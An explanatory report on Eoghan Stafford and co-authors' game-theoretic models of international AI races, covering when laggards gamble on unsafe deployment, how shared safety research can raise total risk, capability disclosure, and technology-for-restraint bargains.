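# What Eoghan Stafford's models of AI races imply for international governance

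## Judging how dangerous a technology race is

A technology race is a contest in which rival states or companies each try to be first to develop and use a new technology. When nobody yet understands the technology well, haste can cause accidents that harm all the contestants and bystanders. Economists and political scientists study such races with formal models, which are simplified games in which each player picks the action that serves it best, given what the others do. In 2022 Eoghan Stafford co-wrote three papers that apply such models, mainly to artificial intelligence (AI). Stafford was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that began at Oxford University and is now independent.

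Of the three papers, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, bears most directly on how dangerous a race is. It examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. Trager was a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, now heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to his profile at Oxford's AIGI. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager, examines bargains in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the state behind gives up the most dangerous technology. The third, an August 2022 working paper by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, examines how developers respond to safety breakthroughs. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive web app from it with Trager's help.

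The first two are public drafts. Each is marked "Preliminary" on its title page, with a request not to cite or distribute it without permission. GovAI's web pages for *Safety Not Guaranteed* and *The IAEA Solution* list no journal version. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) still cited *Safety Not Guaranteed* as a GovAI technical report from November 2022.

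States race because being first may bring a lasting military or political advantage. Stafford and colleagues argue that AI strengthens this incentive because it scales up quickly, so one breakthrough could sharply shift the balance of power. But rushing to develop AI endangers everyone. An AI system that analyses intelligence might wrongly report an imminent attack, or thieves might steal an AI cyberweapon and use it against everyone. States traded safety for performance before AI, too. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first contacting him, which made the defence more reliable but an unintended nuclear war more likely.

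### How the model works

Two states compete to be first to use a technology successfully. Each has a technical knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. The state with more knowledge is the leader, the one with less is the laggard, and the difference between their levels is the gap. Each state can see both levels. At the end of every period, each has the same independent chance of moving up one level, so a laggard may catch up or overtake the leader.

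In each period, the two states simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can choose full implementation, which is the most capable version it can build and also the riskiest. A state at level 2 can instead choose partial implementation, which means deploying at capability level 1 with a safer design that it understands better. A state at level 1 doesn't have this option, so anything it deploys is at the edge of its understanding. Most of what follows depends on this difference. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause an accident, so the first state to reach that level wins.

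A period can end in victory for one side, a shared disaster or the status quo. A shared disaster is an unintended catastrophe that is caused by either state's deployment and harms both. If the status quo holds, play continues. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race. If their versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which state goes first.

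Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. Enmity measures how bad it is for a state if its rival wins, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a shared disaster). If nobody ever wins, both states bear a cost smaller than e. The scale comes from a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Stafford and colleagues illustrate enmity with the example of a new American weapon, which Britain would hardly trade safety for speed to match, though Russia might.

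The authors solve the game by finding equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither state gains by departing alone. They consider only strategies that depend on the current knowledge levels, which excludes agreements backed by threats of later punishment. When several equilibria exist, they report the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results are best cases in that sense. Real rivals may each be willing to hold back if the other does, and still fail to coordinate.

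### Why a capable laggard gambles

A laggard at level 1 whose rival is already deploying cautiously at level 2 can either wait or gamble by deploying now. If it waits, it may catch up and then deploy at the same capability with much less risk, but the leader may win first. How much that matters depends on enmity. Whether a gamble could prevent the leader's win depends on what can be called low-tech performance, the chance that one deployment at the lower capability level ends the race, by victory or disaster. If the risk of disaster is fixed, higher low-tech performance means a better chance of winning.

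A laggard that hates its rival and has a usable weapon cuts corners on safety. If its weapon would almost certainly fail, it gives up until it knows more, however much it hates the leader, because deploying would add danger but hardly improve its chance of winning. A laggard that cuts corners can also make the leader more reckless. If the laggard is likely to cause a disaster that hurts both, the leader gains by ending the race sooner, even if its own deployment is riskier as a result.

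Proposition 2 of the paper turns this into a rule for comparing a race with a gap (levels 2 and 1) to a tie (both at level 2). It holds when partial implementation is safe enough, full implementation is moderately risky, and research is either slow enough or fast enough. The deciding quantity is enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

- At or below twice the risk of partial implementation, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk of disaster.
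- Above that level but no higher than a second threshold, the laggard waits, and a tie is riskier than a gap.
- Above the second threshold the laggard gambles, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

The numbers behind one of the paper's charts show how sharp the change is. The risk of disaster is 0.11 for each full implementation and 0.01 for each partial one, and research is slow, with a 1 percent chance of progress per period. The two tests below are this report's own simplified arithmetic, based on the paper's payoffs. They take low-tech performance to be 0.14 and assume that deployments, once they start, nearly always end the race before anyone learns more.

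If two tied states both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing the race, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. A state that keeps deploying partially instead ends the race in disaster in 1 case out of 14 and wins in the other 13. With disaster counted as a loss of 1, its expected loss is 1/14. Waiting is therefore at least as good if enmity is no more than about 0.14.

When one state is behind, each partial deployment by the leader gives the laggard an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster plus e × 0.13 from defeat. The laggard's own deployment carries a 0.11 chance of disaster and only a 0.03 chance of victory, so its expected loss is 0.11. These losses are directly comparable because both kinds of deployment end the race equally often. The laggard deploys if 0.01 + e × 0.13 exceeds 0.11, which happens once enmity (e) passes about 0.77.

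| Enmity | e × 0.14 (waiting is stable up to 0.02) | 0.01 + e × 0.13 (laggard gambles above 0.11) | What happens with a gap | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.023 | Both wait | None | None |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.075 | Leader deploys partially, laggard waits | About 7% | About 7%, a fraction higher |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.127 | Leader deploys partially, laggard gambles | About 43% | About 7% |

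The last two columns follow from the same simplification. At enmity 0.9, half of the races with a gap end with a deployment by the leader, and 1 in 14 of those endings is a disaster. The other half end with a deployment by the laggard, and 11 in 14 of those are disasters. The average is 43 percent. The two halves of the gap result therefore differ greatly in size in this example. At moderate enmity a tie is barely more dangerous than a gap, while at high enmity a gap is about six times as dangerous as a tie.

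A weaker laggard will gamble only if enmity is higher. If its low-tech performance is 0.12 instead of 0.14, the enmity required rises from 0.77 to 0.91.

### How far the result holds

Stafford and colleagues check the result in three variants of the model. If an accident harms only the state that caused it, Proposition 2 still holds, although leaders have one less reason to rush because they no longer need to prevent a rival's disaster. If even level 3 is unsafe, the pattern is largely the same. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and safest when either is low. With three racers, one leader and two laggards are safest when enmity or low-tech performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

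These variants keep the basic structure, so a model built differently is a harder test. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing for it at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find that the pressure to cut corners is greatest when the states are nearly tied, because a small sacrifice of safety can then change who wins. Stafford and colleagues reach the opposite result at high enmity because their tied states have a safer version to deploy, and because one state's chance of ending the race does not depend on its rival's position. The two models give partly similar results for laggards, since under some conditions in the Roussel model the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. In both models, restraint is also easier when losing is less harmful.

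There is little evidence from human behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han paired online participants in a race for a prize, in which an unsafe move brought 1.5 steps of progress instead of 1 but raised the player's own risk of losing everything. In data on 338 people, those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often. This analysis was not planned in advance, and the effect is fragile. It is statistically significant when controlling for each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not without that control (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move was a stronger predictor. Because the risk was private, the experiment is closer to the first of the three variants than to a race with shared disasters. It mildly supports the idea that falling behind makes people more reckless, but it doesn't support any particular threshold.

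One of several assumptions that matter more for a government than for a theorist is that a shared disaster is worse than losing. Stafford and colleagues call this an important condition on the scope of their analysis. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. This can be consistent with the assumption, because in the model a state that is otherwise sure to lose will accept any gamble whose chance of disaster is below its enmity, e, provided it wins when no disaster occurs. With enmity of 0.3, for example, it would accept a 25 percent risk. Only leaders who would rather see a catastrophe than a rival's victory fall outside the model, and they would presumably gamble more readily.

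The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, though private companies do much of the work on AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model a race among firms and find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. If that is right, fierce competition among a country's companies could create large risks even when its government feels little hostility towards any other, and better diplomatic relations would not reduce the risk from that competition.

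The model also assumes that players can see each other's knowledge levels, which governments do not. Trager dropped this assumption in a later paper with Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), in which information about a rival can make a race either less or more dangerous. Hidden knowledge levels also make Proposition 2 hard to apply, because a laggard that looks hopeless from outside may be capable and hiding its progress.

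Finally, research in Stafford's model proceeds at a fixed pace, so a state can show restraint only by holding back from deployment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. When the danger of running ahead of safety is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may voluntarily pause while the follower catches up. Because Stafford's model lacks that option, it may overstate the danger of a race whose risks are large and plain to both sides. The model can also understate the danger, because each step in knowledge brings the same gain in safety however hard the states compete. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing cuts into safety research, so that less safety progress accompanies each level of capability. Stafford and colleagues also considered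 the case where research becomes ruinously expensive, which could tempt a state to deploy early just to end the race. They expect this to be rare because they found it hard to identify a historical case.

### Narrowing or widening the gap

Enmity is the safest quantity for a government to try to change. Lowering it never raises the minimum risk of disaster in the model, while most other changes can help or harm depending on circumstances. But lowering it does not always help. In the worked example, when there is a gap between the competitors, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.7 stops the laggard from gambling and cuts the risk from about 43 percent to 7 percent. Reducing it further to 0.5 has no additional effect.

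The effect of changing the gap is much less predictable. Aid that brings a reckless laggard level with the leader removes its reason to gamble. Smaller amounts of aid can make the race more dangerous by giving a laggard that had no hope of winning just enough capability to gamble. At enmity 0.85, raising low-tech performance from 0.12 to 0.14 is enough to do this. Export controls make the race safer if they leave the laggard so weak that it stops competing, but more dangerous if they keep it behind but still capable. They may also increase enmity, which the model treats as fixed. To know which case applies, a government would need far better estimates of enmity and low-tech performance than anyone has.

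Stafford and colleagues consider what middle powers could do while two great powers compete. They accept that the world might sometimes be safer if outsiders helped the laggard catch up, or helped the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gave up. But they warn against reading the model as advice to manage the gap between rivals, which may not be the best option even for third parties. Institutions that build trust, or a mix of rewards and penalties that dissuades both rivals from deploying a particular risky technology, may do more good. They recommend using the gap result to identify dangerous moments in a race, when a government should consider every policy available to it.

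## Deciding whether to share safety research and capability information

Besides changing the gap with its rival, a government can change what the rival knows. It can share safety methods, which change how dangerous it is for the rival to deploy the technology. It can also reveal how far its own programme has got, which changes how likely the rival thinks it is to win. A government might have good reason to share one and not the other.

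### How a safety advance can raise the total risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. Modeling Cooperation points out that with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, the extra risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Stafford and colleagues show that in a technology race, the extra risk can outweigh the benefit.

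The paper's example is a race with a leader at level 2, a laggard at level 1 and enmity of 0.3. Each partial implementation carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, low-tech performance is 0.5, and each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level each period. The paper then varies the risk of full implementation and finds two points at which behaviour changes. The overall risks in the last column were calculated for this report from the same settings.

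| Risk of each full implementation | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to about 17% | Full | Full | Full | Rises from about 5% to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Partial | About 4% |

Above 17 percent, the laggard does better to wait than to gamble, so the leader has no reckless rival to pre-empt and can use its safer version. Above 20 percent, even tied states prefer partial implementation. The leader then has less to fear from the laggard catching up, so it stops deploying and waits for mastery.

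Safety research moves a race up this table. Suppose an advance cuts the risk of full implementation from 25 to 15 percent. Before the advance, both states held back and the overall risk was about 4 percent. Afterwards, both deploy the most capable version they can build, and the overall risk rises to about 16 percent because the large increase in dangerous deployments outweighs the lower risk of each one.

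Stafford and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen between tied states if low-tech performance is in a middle range and partial implementation is safe enough. Their numerical calculations suggest that it can also happen in a wide range of races where one state is ahead.

Safety help is most likely to backfire between rivals who are being careful. High enmity makes this less likely, because hostile states are already deploying the dangerous version. If enmity in the example is 0.6 instead of 0.3, everyone keeps deploying fully until the risk of doing so reaches about 31 percent. The same advance, which cuts that risk from 25 to 15 percent, then changes nobody's behaviour and lowers the overall risk from about 27 to 16 percent.

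Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety research until it has gone far enough to reduce the risk substantially, though they don't conclude that sharing it is generally harmful. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. When they wrote, the major military powers had held back from fielding such weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while serious risks remained.

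Their other suggestion is to make a less potent version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one. This is the better option in the worked example. Even if research cut the risk of full implementation to 5 percent, the same as partial implementation, the overall risk would be about 5 percent, still slightly higher than when both states held back. Cutting the risk of partial implementation from 5 to 2 percent would lead tied states to keep to the safer version whenever full implementation carries a risk above about 17 percent, rather than 20.

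### How likely a net increase is

The safety-performance tradeoff model, from the August 2022 working paper behind the web app, is more reassuring. It starts from a curve showing the best performance developers can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lets them become safer at the same performance, but it also lets them move along the curve towards more performance and more risk. Competition pushes them towards more performance, which can cancel the safety benefit entirely. But a breakthrough leaves the world worse off only if it improves safety at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the contest. In its note on the web app, Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and says a net increase in risk is "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

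The two models' results differ partly because the models describe different choices. In the tradeoff model, developers can adjust their risk by small amounts, so a small advance normally produces a small response. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state has at most two versions to choose from, and the advance applies only to the more dangerous one, so a small improvement can lead a state to deploy instead of waiting. This is a fair description of a government deciding whether to field a new weapon, but it is less accurate for a company that releases a slightly better system every few weeks.

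Stafford's models imply that safety research most benefits developers that care little about safety. In the tradeoff model, these developers already operate at a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't turn a safety gain into more capability, so the gain reduces risk. Cautious developers can use a safety gain to speed up, so only large gains are sure to reduce risk.

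Newer models also give reasons to expect some benefit from sharing safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because two firms that stay within the limits of safety can then advance nearly as fast as two that race. But racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety improves.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies in a scenario where racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk to 54 percent. A shared rule on how much computing power the companies put into capability research lowers it to 4 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that safety research can be worthwhile but still a weak substitute for slowing down.

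None of this is direct evidence of how rival states respond to safety help. The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on this technology during the Cold War. Both countries had already deployed thousands of weapons, so safety help should have worked in this case, according to the model. The precedent is little evidence of what would happen with a technology that a rival is still reluctant to use.

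In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied transfers of nuclear safety technology between rivals. Ding mainly argues that complex safety technology is hard to pass on without regular contact between technical experts, because a written description leaves out much of what the recipient needs to know. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests, based on permissive action links (PALs), that later cooperation may depend on experts having already worked together.

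The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Only an unofficial dialogue between experts remains, and they met again in July 2026.

RAND also warns that help with safety may advance China's AI capabilities. It therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and start with topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. This problem is separate from risk compensation, since a shared method can narrow the capability gap without encouraging deployment, or the reverse.

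### What happens when rivals can see each other's capabilities

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the fullest treatment of capability information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023), which Stafford did not co-author.

In their model, each of two states has a capability level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. Only the winner uses the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity works as it does in Stafford's model. But each state chooses only once, so neither can wait to learn more or retaliate later.

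The better performer doesn't always win. The decisiveness of a race is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners brings a bigger reward.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: no information, where states don't know even their own capability; private information, where each knows only its own; and public information, where each also knows its rival's. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information, since a state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has less reason to gamble. This result is of little practical use, because real governments know something about their own programmes.

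When capabilities are private, the main danger comes from weak states, which suspect they are behind and cut corners on safety to compensate. If capabilities are published, a weak state may learn that it has no chance and stop trying so hard. But two states may also learn that they are nearly level, and then both sacrifice safety for the small advantage that would decide the race. In the paper's main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous just above that.

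The limiting case, in which the better performer always wins, shows why the gap matters so much. A laggard that wins gets a payoff equal to its own safety level. If it loses, it gets (1 − enmity) times the leader's safety level. With enmity at 0.9, it will therefore cut its own safety to a tenth of the leader's before it would rather lose. The leader has to give up enough safety to match that, which leads to a simple formula:

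leader's safety = min(1, gap ÷ enmity)

If the gap is 0.09, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. If the gap is 0.72, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

Averaged over all possible gaps, the paper's limiting formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in the main example, whether information is private or public. Making information public raises the risk much only if capabilities vary more widely. For example, with μ at 2.5, the formulas give about 32 percent for public information and 19 percent for private. The crossover at 6 therefore depends on one set of assumptions, and a government shouldn't look for it in a real race.

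In this model, as in that of Roussel and colleagues, a near-tie is the worst situation. Before telling a hostile rival that they are tied, a government would need to know whether both sides have a safer version to fall back on, as tied states do in Stafford's model.

### Historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, one for each combination of information and gap.

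| Case | Information | Gap, as the paper classes it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, 1950s | Private | Large | The United States thought it was far behind and built quickly |
| South African nuclear weapons | Private | Small | A hidden programme set off no race |
| Space race | Public | Small | Sputnik led the United States to speed up its satellite programme |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Most states without nuclear weapons chose not to race |

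The missile case is the most useful. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Khrushchev's boast, which nobody could check, made the buildup worse, and an honest and credible disclosure of Soviet weakness might have prevented some of it.

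The four cases are weak evidence for the model. They were chosen to illustrate the argument, with only one case per combination. Most show how fast or how much a state built, while the model is about how much safety it gave up. The classification is also debatable. South Africa built six weapons over more than a decade, which hardly put it close to either superpower. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained access to civilian technology and avoided international retaliation, so they had reasons for restraint besides knowing they were behind.

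The history of the atomic bomb helps show how to judge decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending rose, and the authors argue that safety received less weight. Decisiveness probably increases as participants become surer that extra effort will bring success.

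In an extension that the paper's introduction calls "safety sharing", the loser's tests contribute to the risk as well as the winner's. The extension does not model giving safety methods to a rival. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful, whatever they know about each other. When the two contribute equally and enmity is 0.9, states with no information choose only 55 percent as much safety as they would if only the winner contributed, unless they were already at or near the maximum. The main model therefore underestimates the risk where either side's accident can cause a shared disaster.

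### When information makes restraint possible

The worry about publicity goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that AI teams take more risks the more they know about each other's capabilities. In its model, the team with the highest performance always wins, so the race has unlimited decisiveness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022 draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*) show that the warning doesn't carry over to less decisive races.

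Stafford and Trager instead object that a model in which everyone moves once can't show whether states would cooperate under threat of later punishment. In a race that continues, a state can also use information about a rival to check whether the rival is keeping an agreement. If the state detects cheating, it can respond by racing again, and that threat may be enough to deter cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh analyze two companies whose internal systems stay hidden until deployment. Suppose both have been advancing at the pace of safety research, which is half of full speed, and deploy each system six months after developing it. If one secretly starts racing, it gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. A longer delay between development and deployment makes secret racing more tempting.

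Shortening the delay before companies see each other's progress helps only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, they race even with no delay, and if it is high enough, each prefers restraint however long the delay. In between, they hold back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in each company could reveal internal progress earlier. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

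This is a stronger argument for transparency than any in the one-move models, but it applies only if each company can see whether the other is speeding up and both share an understanding of what counts as restraint. Without that understanding, a company that publishes a capability score gives its rival a target to beat without helping either company enforce restraint.

Governments may not be able to keep their secrets anyway. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China would probably notice if an American project were close to superintelligence, because it could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But these signs are rough, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that even direct tests of a rival country's models face many difficulties, some caused by the hostile relationship. A government that stays silent may therefore leave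 its rival with an inaccurate estimate rather than none, as happened with Soviet missiles.

Stafford and colleagues briefly consider a world in which great powers can keep no secrets from each other. Stolen knowledge would narrow gaps, with the same mixed effects as aid to a laggard. It could also add competitors, which would make waiting for a safe version look less promising to each of them. A state with a temporary lead would have reason to use it before it disappeared. Stafford and colleagues present these ideas as suspicions that need further study.

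Gan reaches a more hopeful result for an extreme form of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In the paper's scenario, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field lasts 69 months instead of 18. In practice, companies publish after delays and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. The delays bring back the temporary lead that Stafford and colleagues worry about.

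A government thinking about disclosure should first try to establish:

- whether the rival is already using the most dangerous version of the technology, or is holding back because of the risk
- whether the safety method makes a less capable version more attractive, and how much capability it would give away
- how large each side believes the gap to be, and whether the truth would show a near-tie or a hopeless chase
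- how surely a small lead would decide the race
- whether the rival could check the information, and whether there is an agreement that it would help to enforce

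## Trading technology for restraint

Being able to check on a rival helps only if there is an agreement that both sides would rather keep than break. Stafford and Trager look for one in *The IAEA Solution*, their paper on technology-sharing bargains between leader and laggard. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civil nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons. Nobody could force two great powers to honour such a deal, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

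### The race and the bargain

Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a separate fixed chance of causing a failure that hurts both states, such as an accident with a new system. A failure is milder than a shared disaster because the race continues. Discoveries bring immediate benefits. The two states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of anything only it knows.

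The race ends when one state finds transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits that state and harms the other in every later period. Neither state knows how much knowledge this will take. Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has the same chance of being the breakthrough.

Without a deal, the two states usually race. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a state that falls far enough behind drops out for good. If the benefits are large, both states keep researching until one finds transformative AI.

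Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The exception is the last discovery, transformative AI itself, when the leader transfers nothing. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, cooperation ends permanently and the race resumes.

The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has tested. Stafford and Trager assume that technology shared this way carries no risk of failure. That assumption is optimistic given Ding's argument that complex safety technology is hard to pass on.

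### Which gaps allow a deal

In the model, a large lead ends the race if the everyday benefits of AI are small enough. The laggard may give up. Or it may still want to do research for the everyday benefits, but its failures would be so harmful that the leader shares technology to prevent them.

If the everyday benefits are larger, neither of these things happens. The laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and a leader with a big lead would rather accept the extra failures than give its discoveries away. A deal is then possible only when the gap is moderate. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The laggard has to be close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to doubt that it can win. The effect appears when discoveries come quickly, each is unlikely to be transformative AI, and the stakes of the race are high. If the everyday benefits are larger still,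 no deal is possible at any gap.

In the paper's main example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and each state that does research causes failures that reduce both sides' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average. Finding transformative AI adds 1 per period to a state's payoff, and losing the race subtracts 4 per period. Both states value a payoff in the next period at 95 percent of the same payoff today.

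With these settings, the deal holds at a gap of 2. The laggard defects at a gap of 1, and the leader defects at 3 or more. The figures in the table are not in the paper but follow from its settings. Each figure is the sum of a state's future payoffs, excluding those from knowledge it already has. The leader's figures apply just after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share it.

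| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader defects |

The deal is worth the same at every gap because it keeps the gap constant, but each side's prospects in a race depend on the gap's size. By the same calculation, the laggard would win about 35 percent of races that start from a gap of 1, 24 percent from a gap of 2 and 17 percent from a gap of 3.

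A leader that shares a discovery gives up half its benefit forever, a total loss of about 8.6. If the leader withholds a discovery at a gap of 2, it moves a step further ahead, so the race starts at a gap of 3. It would lose that race 17 percent of the time, which is enough to make sharing worthwhile. If it withholds at a gap of 3, it would lose the resulting race only 12 percent of the time, so it stops sharing.

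If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard has less to fear from losing, so it accepts the deal even at a gap of 1, where the deal is worth 23.5 and a race 21.0. But the leader also has less to fear, so it defects at every gap. Sharing is still worth 26.8 to the leader, because it never loses under the deal, while withholding is now worth 27.9 at a gap of 1 and more at larger gaps. A larger penalty for losing can make cooperation possible because fear of losing is the leader's main reason to share.

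Even where the deal holds, the leader prefers it by only 0.8, or about 3 percent. No government could estimate its prospects that precisely, so the example doesn't show which real gaps would allow a deal. It does suggest a risk in using export controls to gain bargaining power, because controls that widen the gap may make the laggard more willing to deal while removing the leader's reason to deal. Stafford and colleagues describe a different danger, in which a capable laggard gambles on an unsafe deployment.

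### Why payments can fail

More simply, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that this sometimes works, including in some cases where sharing technology does not. Payments also have an advantage, because the laggard falls further behind over time and so becomes less likely to rejoin the race after an unexpected event.

But the growing gap can also prevent a deal from starting. If a laggard would give up on its own once it was ten discoveries behind, the leader would have no reason to keep paying it after that. If discoveries come quickly, a laggard that is nine behind knows the payments are about to stop, so it is better off racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying when the gap is eight. The same reasoning applies at seven, six and so on, until neither side has a reason to begin the deal. A single large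 payment doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Technology sharing avoids this problem because the laggard never falls further behind. It stays strong enough to punish the leader for cheating, which makes the leader's promise believable. When everyday discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, sharing works where payments fail. When discoveries are slow, payments can last long enough for the laggard to accept them, even if the leader is only one discovery away from stopping them.

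Stafford and Trager also mention, but don't model, the possibility that the leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, for example through an online service. This would probably have the same weakness as payments, because the laggard's own knowledge wouldn't grow.

### Cheating in secret

Stafford and Trager first assume that each state can see whether the other is keeping the deal, then relax this assumption in two extensions of the model.

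In the first, the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving technology. It may reach transformative AI first if the research goes well, and is no further behind than when the deal began if it goes badly. The laggard can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and if its research causes a failure, the leader realises that the laggard has been doing research and ends the deal.

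In some settings, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader expects it to cheat and never agrees to share its technology. In others, the laggard stays honest even though nobody is checking, because it prefers free technology to paying for its own research. This happens, for instance, when transformative AI is likely to be many periods away, or when failures are very likely or very damaging.

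In the second extension, the laggard can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so it can't tell whether the leader is sharing what it promised. The states agree instead that the leader will hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. But if the leader goes too long without a discovery, the gap can close completely, leaving it with nothing to hand over. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the race resumes. A deal can still work if the chance and benefit of each discovery are moderate and each discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI.

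These results come from computer searches over the model's settings, which show that deals without monitoring are possible but not that they are common. Each extension also hides information from only one side, whereas real rivals would both have secrets.

Stafford and Trager give some informal reasons to expect less trouble in practice. A leader usually can't profit commercially from a discovery it hides. A little cheating by the laggard may not worry the leader, and being able to cheat a little might even persuade some laggards to join. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that a rival could probably notice. But they think real agreements will often need some way to verify compliance, or at least to detect large-scale cheating.

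A real agreement would also have to define what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### The nuclear precedent

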